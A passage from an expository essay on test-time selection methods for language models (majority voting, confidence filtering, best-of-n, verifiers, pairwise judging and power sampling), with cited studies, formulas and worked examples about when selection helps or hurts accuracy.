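The same mathematics makes a vote over many attempts less accurate than a single attempt when a wrong answer is the most probable one. Imagine a network that tends to add the two discounts in the coat problem. It answers 52 euros in 45% of attempts, the correct 54 in 30%, and various other numbers in the remaining 25%. The chance that ten attempts include at least one 54 is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, so coverage is high. But a single attempt is right 30% of the time, while a vote over 100 attempts is right less than 4% of the time, and this chance approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

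Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for any problem with a single most probable answer, the vote converges to that answer as the number of attempts grows. The average accuracy of voting on a benchmark therefore converges to the share of problems on which the network's most probable answer is right. They call this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution. When the most probable answer is wrong but the right one has some chance of appearing, more attempts push coverage towards 100% and the accuracy of the vote towards zero. The proof needs little more than the law of large numbers, which also underlies List and Goodin's theorem.

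Bay and Yearick analysed attempts that other researchers had published. In one set, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, made 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting over about 64 attempts raised this to 45%, and further attempts changed little. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt, reached 88%, so the right answer lost the vote on 43% of the problems. On GSM8K, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage and 87% accuracy by voting.

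Coverage may exaggerate what the networks could do because it counts right final answers reached by luck, as in attempt 4 at the coat problem, and 10,000 attempts leave plenty of room for luck. The paper's title also needs careful reading, because although more sampling hurts on problems whose most common answer is wrong, average accuracy in the competition data levelled off instead of falling.

The competition data also illustrate List and Goodin's point. The network was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%. So on most of the problems that voting got right, the right answer won without a majority, because the wrong answers were scattered.

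Bay and Yearick recommend stopping once the vote has settled. They estimate when that happens using the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_a p(a)^2$, where $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. Four equally probable answers give an effective number of 4. The median in the competition data was about 13. But this method underestimates how many votes a close contest needs. List and Goodin's example of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% also has an effective number of almost exactly 4, and a thousand votes don't reliably settle that contest.

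### How much correlated attempts are worth

Bay and Yearick describe a second limit, the correlation ceiling, which is easy to confuse with the modal one. Survey statisticians have long known that two people from the same household tell a pollster less than two people from different households, because their answers tend to be alike. If $n$ answers have an average correlation of $r$ with one another, they are worth only

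$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent answers. For example, 64 attempts with a correlation of 0.2 count as $64/13.6$, or about 4.7. However large $n$ becomes, the result can't exceed $1/r$, which is 5 in this case.

According to Bay and Yearick, the formula applies to estimating a network's average accuracy, not to choosing an answer, so it doesn't show that a vote among 64 attempts really has fewer than five voters. Across a benchmark, if one attempt at a problem is right, the problem is probably easy, so other attempts at it are probably right too. Bay and Yearick measured correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 from this source. Ten thousand attempts at one problem therefore give about as much information about accuracy on the whole benchmark as two independent attempts would.

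Once the problem is held fixed, this source of correlation disappears. The remaining correlation between repeated attempts at the same problem was about 0.0007. Voting is limited because a wrong answer can be the most probable one, even if every attempt is independent.

Correlated errors limit the benefit of voting among different models. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are worth about two independent ones.

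### Votes that use more than the count

A plain count requires answers that a program can match. If two attempts express the same idea in different words, exact matching treats them as different answers. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) aims to fix this weakness. A simple remedy for computer code is to run the programs and group those that produce the same output, but there is no simple remedy for essays or summaries.

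In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) had the network compare the responses. The outer loop puts all the responses into one new prompt and asks the network to choose the most consistent one. In one of their examples, the question called for a list of names and no two responses gave the same list, so counting identical answers could not have produced a winner. The network chose the list whose names came up most often in the others.

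With eight responses per question, this worked about as well as a plain vote on tasks where votes can be counted. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with the new method and 90.4% with a plain vote. TruthfulQA's questions are open-ended, so a plain vote isn't possible. An automatic judge rated 67.7% of the selected answers truthful, compared with 62.1% for greedy decoding. With 16 responses, accuracy on GSM8K fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network had trouble with the longer prompt and counted imperfectly.

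When the researchers asked the network to choose the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, the chosen summaries of government reports were closer to those written by experts. The method was then no longer a vote, because the network was selecting responses for detail rather than agreement.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, kept the count but changed who gets to vote. (The method, DeepConf for short, is not Google's Deep Think.) They measure how concentrated the network's probabilities were as it wrote each attempt. At each position $i$, they take the $k$ most probable tokens and compute

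$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th of these tokens. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, so $C_i$ is high. If the probability is spread over several tokens, $C_i$ is low.

Averaging confidence over a whole attempt can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. Fu and colleagues therefore also calculate confidence over shorter stretches, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident parts of the chain. The outer loop then discards the attempts with the lowest scores and takes a confidence-weighted vote among the rest.

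The table shows their results with 512 attempts per problem on two 2025 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. "Weighted" means all 512 attempts vote, each weighted by its average confidence. "Filtered" means only the 10% of attempts with the most confident endings vote, or about 51.

| Model and competition | Single attempt | Plain vote | Weighted | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
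| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The headline result is 99.9% on AIME with GPT-OSS-120B. AIME has only 30 problems, so the improvement over a plain vote is about one problem. The 14-point gain for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT is more impressive, but GPT-OSS-120B lost four points on the same competition. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident but wrong attempts.

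Weighting alone had almost no effect, much as Wang and colleagues had found with probabilities. The gains came from discarding most of the attempts. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that, with 128 attempts per question, filters of this type changed the vote only marginally unless they kept just 10% of the attempts.

Filtering attempts before the vote can let the right answer win even if a wrong answer was originally more common. Suppose the network that tends to add discounts makes 1,000 attempts, of which 300 give the right answer, 54, and 450 give 52. If a confidence filter keeps a fifth of the attempts that end in 54 and a tenth of those that end in 52, the right answer wins by 60 votes to 45. But if the network is more confident when it adds the discounts, the filter increases the wrong answer's share of the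 vote.

A second version of DeepConf completes 16 attempts to set a confidence threshold, then cuts off any later attempt as soon as its confidence falls below that threshold. It stops generating attempts once one answer has a large enough share of the vote. On AIME with GPT-OSS-120B, this reduced generated tokens by 84.7%, with accuracy of 97.9% compared with 97.1% for a plain vote.

Confidence in this sense is a property of how the network wrote the text, and it can be high for a bad argument. Fu and colleagues observe that confidence falls sharply around repeated expressions such as "wait", "however" and "think again", and that errors tend to follow. So an attempt may lose its vote because it contains second thoughts, which in a person would often be a sign of careful deliberation. Low confidence may be a sound statistical signal of trouble, but it doesn't distinguish an attempt that is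 repeating itself from one that has just caught a mistake. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compared nine models on six benchmarks and found that selection by confidence improved the quality of the reasoning in some cases and worsened it in others.

### A majority without a shared reason

A vote can also return an answer whose grounds most of the attempts reject. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss this problem for groups of people, and their main example comes from legal scholars. A court must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q), and not otherwise. The same pattern can occur if a language model makes three attempts at the question:

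| | P: valid contract? | Q: breach? | P and Q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Attempt 2 | yes | no | no |
| Attempt 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each attempt is consistent. Two of the three accept that there was a contract, and two accept that there was a breach, but the majority answer on liability is no. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group can vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, and the two procedures may give opposite results.

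Self-consistency votes only on the conclusion. It returns "not liable", and the result contains no contradiction because it doesn't include a finding on the contract or the breach. But the vote doesn't explain why the defendant isn't liable, since "there was no contract" and "there was no breach" each appeared in only one of the three attempts. The program could display attempt 2 as the explanation, but the other two attempts contradict its reason.

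In an even starker case, three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though each condition has majority support. A vote can therefore be unanimous even when every voter has a different reason.

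List and Pettit also prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If a procedure accepts every possible combination of rational individual judgements, treats all individuals equally and treats all propositions alike, it cannot guarantee a collective set of judgements that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

One possible solution is to give some propositions priority. An outer loop could count votes on the contract and the breach separately and derive the liability from the results. It would then respond to some of the reasoning. But someone would have to decide which steps count as premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. This method would also be hard to apply to ordinary attempts, which often divide a problem in different ways. The five attempts at the coat problem, for example, did not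 all address the same premises.

### When agreement is evidence

A defender of voting can reply that agreement is itself a reason to believe an answer. Wang and colleagues draw a comparison with people, who are more confident in an answer when several ways of thinking lead to it. If 40 accountants work out a tax bill separately and 35 arrive at the same figure, you have an excellent reason to believe it, even without seeing their calculations.

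The accountants' agreement is a better reason to trust their figure when they were unlikely to agree on a wrong one. Suppose a network is right 60% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, at 4% each. Two attempts are both right 36% of the time and agree on a wrong answer only 1.6% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 96% of the time. Now suppose that every error leads to the same wrong answer. Two attempts then agree on it 16% of the time, so when they agree, they are right only about 69% of the time.

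Using different methods helps because their errors are less likely to coincide. Attempts 1 and 5 at the coat problem did different calculations and both got 54, which is better evidence than the same calculation written out twice. But different methods can also reach the same wrong answer by accident, as attempts 2 and 3 did when separate mistakes led them to 52. A plain vote doesn't take into account whether the methods differed.

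The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can be causally independent, in that no voter influences another, and still go wrong together because they have common causes, such as the same misleading witness. Treating the common causes as fixed makes the votes independent, but the voters also need to be reliable given those particular causes, and with a misleading witness they may not be. Holding more of the common causes fixed makes independence more plausible but reliability less plausible.

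The encyclopedia is discussing people, but its description fits repeated attempts by a network unusually well. The attempts share their training and their prompt. Once those are fixed, they are independent, because the random draws are separate by design. Reliability can still fail, because a network may tend to give one particular wrong answer to a question. The modal ceiling is this same failure, described in terms of answers.

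Agreement among attempts is good evidence for an answer when the network's errors on the question are scattered, and poor evidence when they have a common source. Wang and colleagues found that agreement on GSM8K was highly correlated with accuracy, so it is useful on typical questions. But a vote of 90% can mean that the network solved the problem or that it made the same mistake repeatedly, and drawing more attempts won't show which happened.

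### How far voting resembles deliberation

Voting compares the attempts only by checking whether their answers match. It doesn't assess whether one attempt is better than another, as Aristotle's deliberator does when he considers which of several means is easiest and best. Chen and colleagues' method makes a fuller comparison because the network receives all the responses together, although the standard instruction is still to look for agreement.

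A plain vote doesn't respond to reasons. If someone replaced the reasoning in every attempt with nonsense and left the final answers alone, the result would be the same. The result can still be well supported, as the defender's point about agreement shows, but the support comes from the pattern of answers and not from the arguments. Boghossian's Taking Condition also requires the reasoner to take agreement as a sign of truth, and here the program's designer does that, not the program. Unlike a plain vote, DeepConf is sensitive to how the network wrote the reasoning, but not to whether one step supports the next. A network that reads all the responses could in principle respond to their arguments, but the experiments don't establish that it does, because an ability to spot similar answers would explain most of the results.

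In a plain vote, no attempt affects any other, and the process ends with the count. In the version of DeepConf that stops attempts early, the first 16 affect how long later ones may continue, but the later attempts can't use anything the first 16 worked out. Chen and colleagues' method comes closest to carrying ideas forward, because the final run of the network can use everything in the earlier responses. But its task is to pick one of them, so a good idea in a losing response goes no further.

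## Scoring complete attempts and keeping the best

Voting returns the most common answer, even when it is wrong. A checker scores each attempt individually, so it can still pick a right answer that appears only rarely. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes this as an advantage of a strong checker over voting. With a weak checker, picking the highest-scoring attempt can be worse than not selecting at all.

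### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

In best-of-n, the outer loop fixes the number of attempts in advance and returns the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write the rule as follows. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the $i$-th attempt and $\hat{r}$ the checker's score, the program returns $y_{i^*}$, where

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i} \hat{r}(x, y_i)$$

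It always returns something, even if all $n$ attempts are bad.

The alternative is to draw attempts one at a time and stop at the first that passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call this resampling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, and distinguish ranking, which picks the best of several attempts, from verification, which accepts or rejects each attempt on its own. Resampling stops at the first attempt that passes, even if it barely passes and the next would have been much better.

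AI researchers use "rejection sampling" loosely for both methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), for example, uses it as another name for best-of-n. The term can also mean keeping only the attempts that pass a checker and training a model on them.

In statistics, the term refers more strictly to a way of drawing samples from one distribution when you can only draw from another. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the network writes attempt $y$, and $\pi^*(y)$ the probability you want $y$ to have.

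1. Choose a number $M$ at least as large as the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ ever gets.
2. Draw an attempt $y$ from the network.
3. Keep it with probability $\pi^*(y)/(M\pi(y))$. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 2.

The attempt you keep has exactly the distribution $\pi^*$. Suppose a network writes a terse solution 80% of the time and a detailed one 20% of the time, and you want each half of the time. The ratios are 0.625 and 2.5, so $M$ is 2.5. You keep every detailed solution and a random quarter of the terse ones. Each draw then has a 20% chance of producing a terse solution you keep and a 20% chance of producing a detailed one, so you keep both kinds equally often. Keeping one solution takes 2.5 draws on average.

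Sampling attempts until one passes is a special case of rejection sampling, in which the acceptance probability is 1 for attempts that pass and 0 for the rest. Best-of-n is not, because whether it keeps an attempt depends on the other attempts' scores.

### Kinds of checker

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* credits best-of-n with a trained scorer to Charniak and Johnson (2005) and to Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who trained networks to check solutions to GSM8K problems. Reward models are a common type of scorer today. Gao and colleagues used language models with an extra output that gives a single score, trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. A reward model can use any feature of the text that helps with this prediction, whether or not it makes a response better.

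Developers can also skip the training and ask a language model for a verdict, sometimes the same network that wrote the attempts. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed published verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the competition problems of MATH-500, the judges accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority of nine verdicts was no better than a single verdict. On GPQA, however, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, taking nine verdicts on each of 64 attempts per question raised the share of right selections by 4.8 percentage points. Repeated judging helps with mistakes that vary between judges, just as voting helps with mistakes that vary between attempts. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a finer scoring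 scale and separate criteria can also improve selection in long agent tasks.

For computer code, the checker can be a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, had a language model write programs to solve grid puzzles. Each puzzle comes with about three worked examples, so the outer loop could run every candidate program on them. Selecting by this test achieved about 95% of what perfect selection from the same candidates would have. Better selection could have added only a little, and the researchers turned to producing more varied candidates.

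Test suites are often less reliable than this. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the original tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and ran them on a much more thorough set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that turned out to be wrong. Iyengar instead calculated the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests, but there are far fewer of them. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that every right program passes. Then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

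Proof checkers are the most reliable scorers. If a checker accepts a formal proof, the proof is correct. The checker may reject a good proof or fail to finish checking it, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that this matters less than accepting a bad one, since the system can try again. Somebody has to state the problem in formal language first, though, and the checker doesn't test whether that statement captures the intended question.

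### Comparing attempts in pairs

A language model can be much better at choosing between two attempts than at grading one alone. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 pairs of solutions to programming problems. Comparing the two solutions directly was 86% accurate. Grading them separately was only 59% accurate, because the model scored wrong solutions too high.

They built a larger system around these comparisons, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as both author and judge:

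1. The model writes 20 solutions independently.
2. The outer loop pairs each solution with four others at random. For each pair, the model picks the one more likely to be correct, or declares a tie, and briefly explains its verdict.
3. The program turns the verdicts into a ranking. It discards the bottom quarter and keeps the top quarter unchanged.
4. The model rewrites each solution in the top three quarters after reading the criticisms of it. It may also abandon the approach and start again.
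5. After three rounds of steps 2 to 4, each solution faces ten others, and the program returns the one that ranks highest.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each solution a strength $s$ and assumes that solution $i$ beats solution $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The program finds the strengths that best fit the verdicts. This is fairer than counting wins, because some solutions happen to face stronger opponents than others.

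On the 64 hardest of 192 programming problems, a single solution was right 11% of the time. Choosing among the 20 original solutions by pairwise comparison raised this to 23%, and the full procedure raised it to 50%. At least one of the original solutions was right on 50% of these problems, so perfect selection from the originals would also have scored 50%.

The system did less well on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions in many subjects. Two rounds of rewriting lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 54.3%. Accuracy improved in mathematics, biology and physics but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences, a loss of two answers in a category with only eight questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that repeated selection amplifies noise when the judge can't recognise a right answer.

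### When half of what passes is wrong

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) drew attention to the gap between producing a right answer and selecting it. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) kept rising, often along a smooth curve. The accuracy of voting and of selection by reward models levelled off much earlier. In Iyengar's analysis of their data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage on 128 mathematics problems, but voting accuracy stayed near 43%.

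The gains from using a checker also level off as a network makes more attempts. Suppose that 10% of its attempts at a problem are right, and that the checker passes 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 90 of the 100 right ones pass, but so do 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Half of the attempts that pass are therefore wrong, and drawing more attempts doesn't change that proportion.

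Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that returns one of the passing attempts at random, or nothing if none passes. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right, $\tau$ the share of right attempts that pass and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that pass. A single attempt is both right and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and accepted with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. After $n$ attempts, the chance of returning a right answer is

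$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^n\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of passing attempts that are right, so it is the upper limit on accuracy. In the example, $a$ is 0.09 and $s$ is 0.18, so the limit is 0.5.

| Attempts | At least one is right | The system returns a right one |
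|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

With only one attempt, the checker does harm because it sometimes rejects a right answer when there is no other to fall back on. Iyengar found that filtering single attempts with a language-model checker lowered a software bug-fixing agent's success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

To raise the ceiling much, a checker has to pass fewer wrong attempts. If it passed every right attempt but still passed 10% of wrong ones, the ceiling would rise only from 50% to 53%. If it instead passed 1% of wrong attempts, the ceiling would be 91%. The ceiling is also lower on harder problems. If only 1% of attempts were right, the original checker would pass 99 wrong attempts for every 9 right ones, and the ceiling would be about 8%. A checker's approval is therefore least reliable on the problems where selection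 is most needed.

When best-of-n uses a graded score, its accuracy is limited by how many of the very highest-scoring attempts are right. This limit can be higher or lower than with a simple pass mark. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines several weak checkers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring attempt was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than using a single verdict from a judge.

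A wrong answer that passes the tests may be worse than no answer, since a program with a hidden bug can do damage. Stroebl and colleagues gave a system one point for a right program and took points away for a wrong one that passed. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the score was often highest when the system was limited to fewer than ten, and for weak models it was sometimes highest with none. If the first several attempts at a problem fail, the problem is probably hard, so a later attempt that passes is more likely to be wrong.

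### How far best-of-n can move the output

Best-of-n changes how often users see each possible attempt without changing the network. An attempt can win only if it appears in one of the $n$ draws, so best-of-n can make it at most $n$ times as probable as it was in a single draw.

Researchers usually measure the overall change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of each attempt by some factor, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the attempts best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

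To calculate it, rank everything the network might write from the lowest score to the highest. Let $u$ be the position of an attempt in that ranking, so that $u = 0.9$ means it beats 90% of the network's attempts. For a single draw, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The highest of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

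For $n = 16$ this gives $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.84 nats, so best-of-16 makes the attempts it returns about six times as probable on average. The divergence grows slowly with $n$, reaching about 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats at $n = 60{,}000$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The calculation assumes that no two attempts have the same score and that each attempt is very improbable. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally probable, then best-of-16 almost always returns the better one. That doubles its probability, so the divergence is about $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, instead of the 1.84 the formula gives. A pass-or-fail checker also produces many ties. In the example where 18% of attempts pass, the divergence cannot exceed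 $\log(1/0.18)$, or about 1.71 nats, however many attempts the model makes.

### Too much selection

Gao and colleagues used this measure to study what happens as selection against a flawed score becomes stronger. Asking people to judge huge numbers of responses would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in their place and treated its score as the true quality. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it, used the smaller ones to select, and checked the results with the large one. Under best-of-n, true quality followed a curve of the form

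$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. The researchers chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with $n$ up to 60,000. The setup was artificial, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the same pattern appears across training methods and model sizes.

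This is called overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where raising the score lowers true quality. Random errors in the score aren't enough to cause it. Part of the top attempt's score is usually due to a lucky error, so the attempt is worse than its score suggests. But Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, attempts with higher scores are still better on average. Quality falls only if something else goes wrong, such as a few unusual attempts getting scores that are far too high.

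Suppose that one attempt in a thousand is nonsense that the reward model scores above any good solution. With five attempts, the chance of getting at least one of these is 0.5%. With 1,000 attempts it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%, so the system almost always returns nonsense. The reward model may still be accurate on average, because such attempts are too rare to affect its average accuracy much.

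Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Leaving out constants, the gap between the quality of what best-of-n returns and the quality of good responses is at most

$$\frac{A}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where $A$ is larger when the network seldom writes good responses, and $\varepsilon$ is the checker's typical error on the network's ordinary attempts. More attempts shrink the first term and enlarge the second. They also prove that in some cases the damage really does grow in this way.

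Huang and colleagues had a small model, Phi-3-Mini, make 8,192 attempts at each GSM8K problem. When the smallest reward model chose among these attempts, accuracy was 5.6% lower than with single attempts. With the two largest reward models, it was 12% and 13% higher. So a very large $n$ isn't harmful if the reward model is good enough. They also tested a more cautious method based on strict rejection sampling. Higher-scoring attempts are more likely to be kept, but the top-scoring one isn't guaranteed to be chosen. This method removed the loss with the smallest reward model and made little difference with the two largest.

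### Selecting by the network's own probabilities

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use no separate checker and instead favour texts to which the network itself assigns high probability. They aim to draw each complete text $y$ in proportion to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens and $\alpha = 4$. A text that was twice as probable as another then becomes 16 times as probable.

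This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token without looking ahead. In an example adapted from one of theirs, suppose a network working on the coat problem starts correctly 40% of the time, by taking off the first discount, and always continues in the same way. The other 60% of the time it starts by adding the percentages, then continues in one of three equally probable ways, so each of those three texts has a probability of 20%. Setting $\alpha = 2$ squares the probability of each complete text. The good opening then has a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the bad one has $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so the good opening becomes more probable. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares the probabilities of the openings themselves, giving $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for the good one and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ for the bad one, so the bad opening becomes even more common.

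Nobody can calculate $p(y)^\alpha$ for every possible text. Karan and Du instead use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s that improves a sample by repeatedly proposing changes:

1. The network writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the network rewrites everything from that point to the end of the block.
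3. The program compares the new version $y'$ with the current version $y$ and accepts the new one with probability
$$\min\left\{1, \frac{p(y')^\alpha \, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha \, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$
where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current version is $y$. Otherwise it keeps the current version.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the network adds another block, and the process repeats.

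The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers. The last column is for the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
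| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

In these results, power sampling nearly matches reinforcement learning and sometimes beats it. But lowering the temperature alone achieves most of the same improvement over ordinary sampling without generating extra tokens, whereas power sampling generates almost nine times as many. Power sampling's very large lead over reinforcement learning in the last row arises partly because training made Phi-3.5-mini worse at coding.

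A later test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable to power sampling. On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2 to 4 points higher than sampling at a temperature of 0.6, but about 10 to 11 points lower than reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME problems it had no consistent benefit, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Zhang and colleagues also cite 2026 research in which best-of-n recovered most of power sampling's gains.

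Part of the difficulty may be that the program rewrites at random points. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sample Where You Struggle* that $p$ and $p^\alpha$ differ mainly at a few points where the network is uncertain, so most of the rewriting is wasted. They direct the rewriting to those points. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes another way to sample the same distribution, which is 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

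Power sampling is a hard case for the view that selection is done to the network's output from outside. The outer loop decides which version to keep, but it uses only the network's own probabilities. However, these probabilities measure how likely the network is to write a text, and a familiar mistake can be more likely than an unusual but correct argument.

### What the checker reads

Best-of-n picks the attempt that the checker rates highest, so it compares attempts on something closer to merit than popularity. But when the checker scores each attempt separately, the outer loop compares only the scores. Drawing attempts until one passes doesn't compare attempts with each other, though it has something in common with Shepherd's deliberator, who settles on a plan once she recognises that it is good enough. A judge that reads two solutions side by side is closer to Aristotle's deliberator,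 who asks which of several means is best.

Whether the selection responds to reasons depends on what the checker examines. A checker for the coat problem that tests only whether the final number is 54 would pass attempt 4, whose two mistakes cancelled out, as readily as attempts 1 and 5. Unit tests likewise run the finished program without examining the chain of thought that led to it. Passing them can be an excellent reason to trust the program, but it doesn't show that the network reasoned well.

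A formal proof checker is very different because the output it checks is the reasoning itself. It examines every step and rejects an invalid argument even if the conclusion is true, so it is stricter about reasoning than most people are. It still wouldn't satisfy Boghossian, because it applies its rules without taking the premises to support the conclusion, but it might satisfy someone who requires only that the argument's structure determine the result.

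Reward models and language-model judges are harder to classify. They usually receive the whole attempt, so their scores could reflect the reasoning, but might depend mostly on the answer or the style. Replacing the reasoning with nonsense doesn't affect a plain vote. It might well change these scores, but perhaps only because the text looked odd. A better test would compare attempts 1 and 4, which look alike and end in the same number. Power sampling would probably do poorly on it, since it responds to an invalid step only if the step makes the text less probable.

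In the plain methods, little carries over from one attempt to the next, whereas a person who crosses out a paragraph usually remembers what was wrong with it. Best-of-n discards the losing attempts, and the chosen one uses nothing from them. When the outer loop draws attempts until one passes, a failure leads only to another draw from the same prompt. Power sampling keeps the beginning of the current version, so earlier work can shape what follows, but the network writes a new ending without access to the one it may replace.

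OpenDeepThink does have carry-over, because the model reads criticisms of a solution before rewriting it. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues had the model rewrite 306 wrong solutions once. It corrected 48 of them without criticism and 74 with criticisms from four comparisons. Praise alone made almost no difference. The criticisms may not reveal what produced the judge's verdicts, but they affected the later solutions. On the hardest problems, 25 of the 39 points the full system gained over a single attempt came from better solutions, and the other 14 from choosing among them.

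## Searching over unfinished reasoning

Voting and best-of-n choose among complete attempts, so the choice can't change what any attempt contains. When an outer loop selects among partial chains instead, each step it keeps becomes part of the text the network continues from, so an early choice can improve or ruin the rest of the chain.

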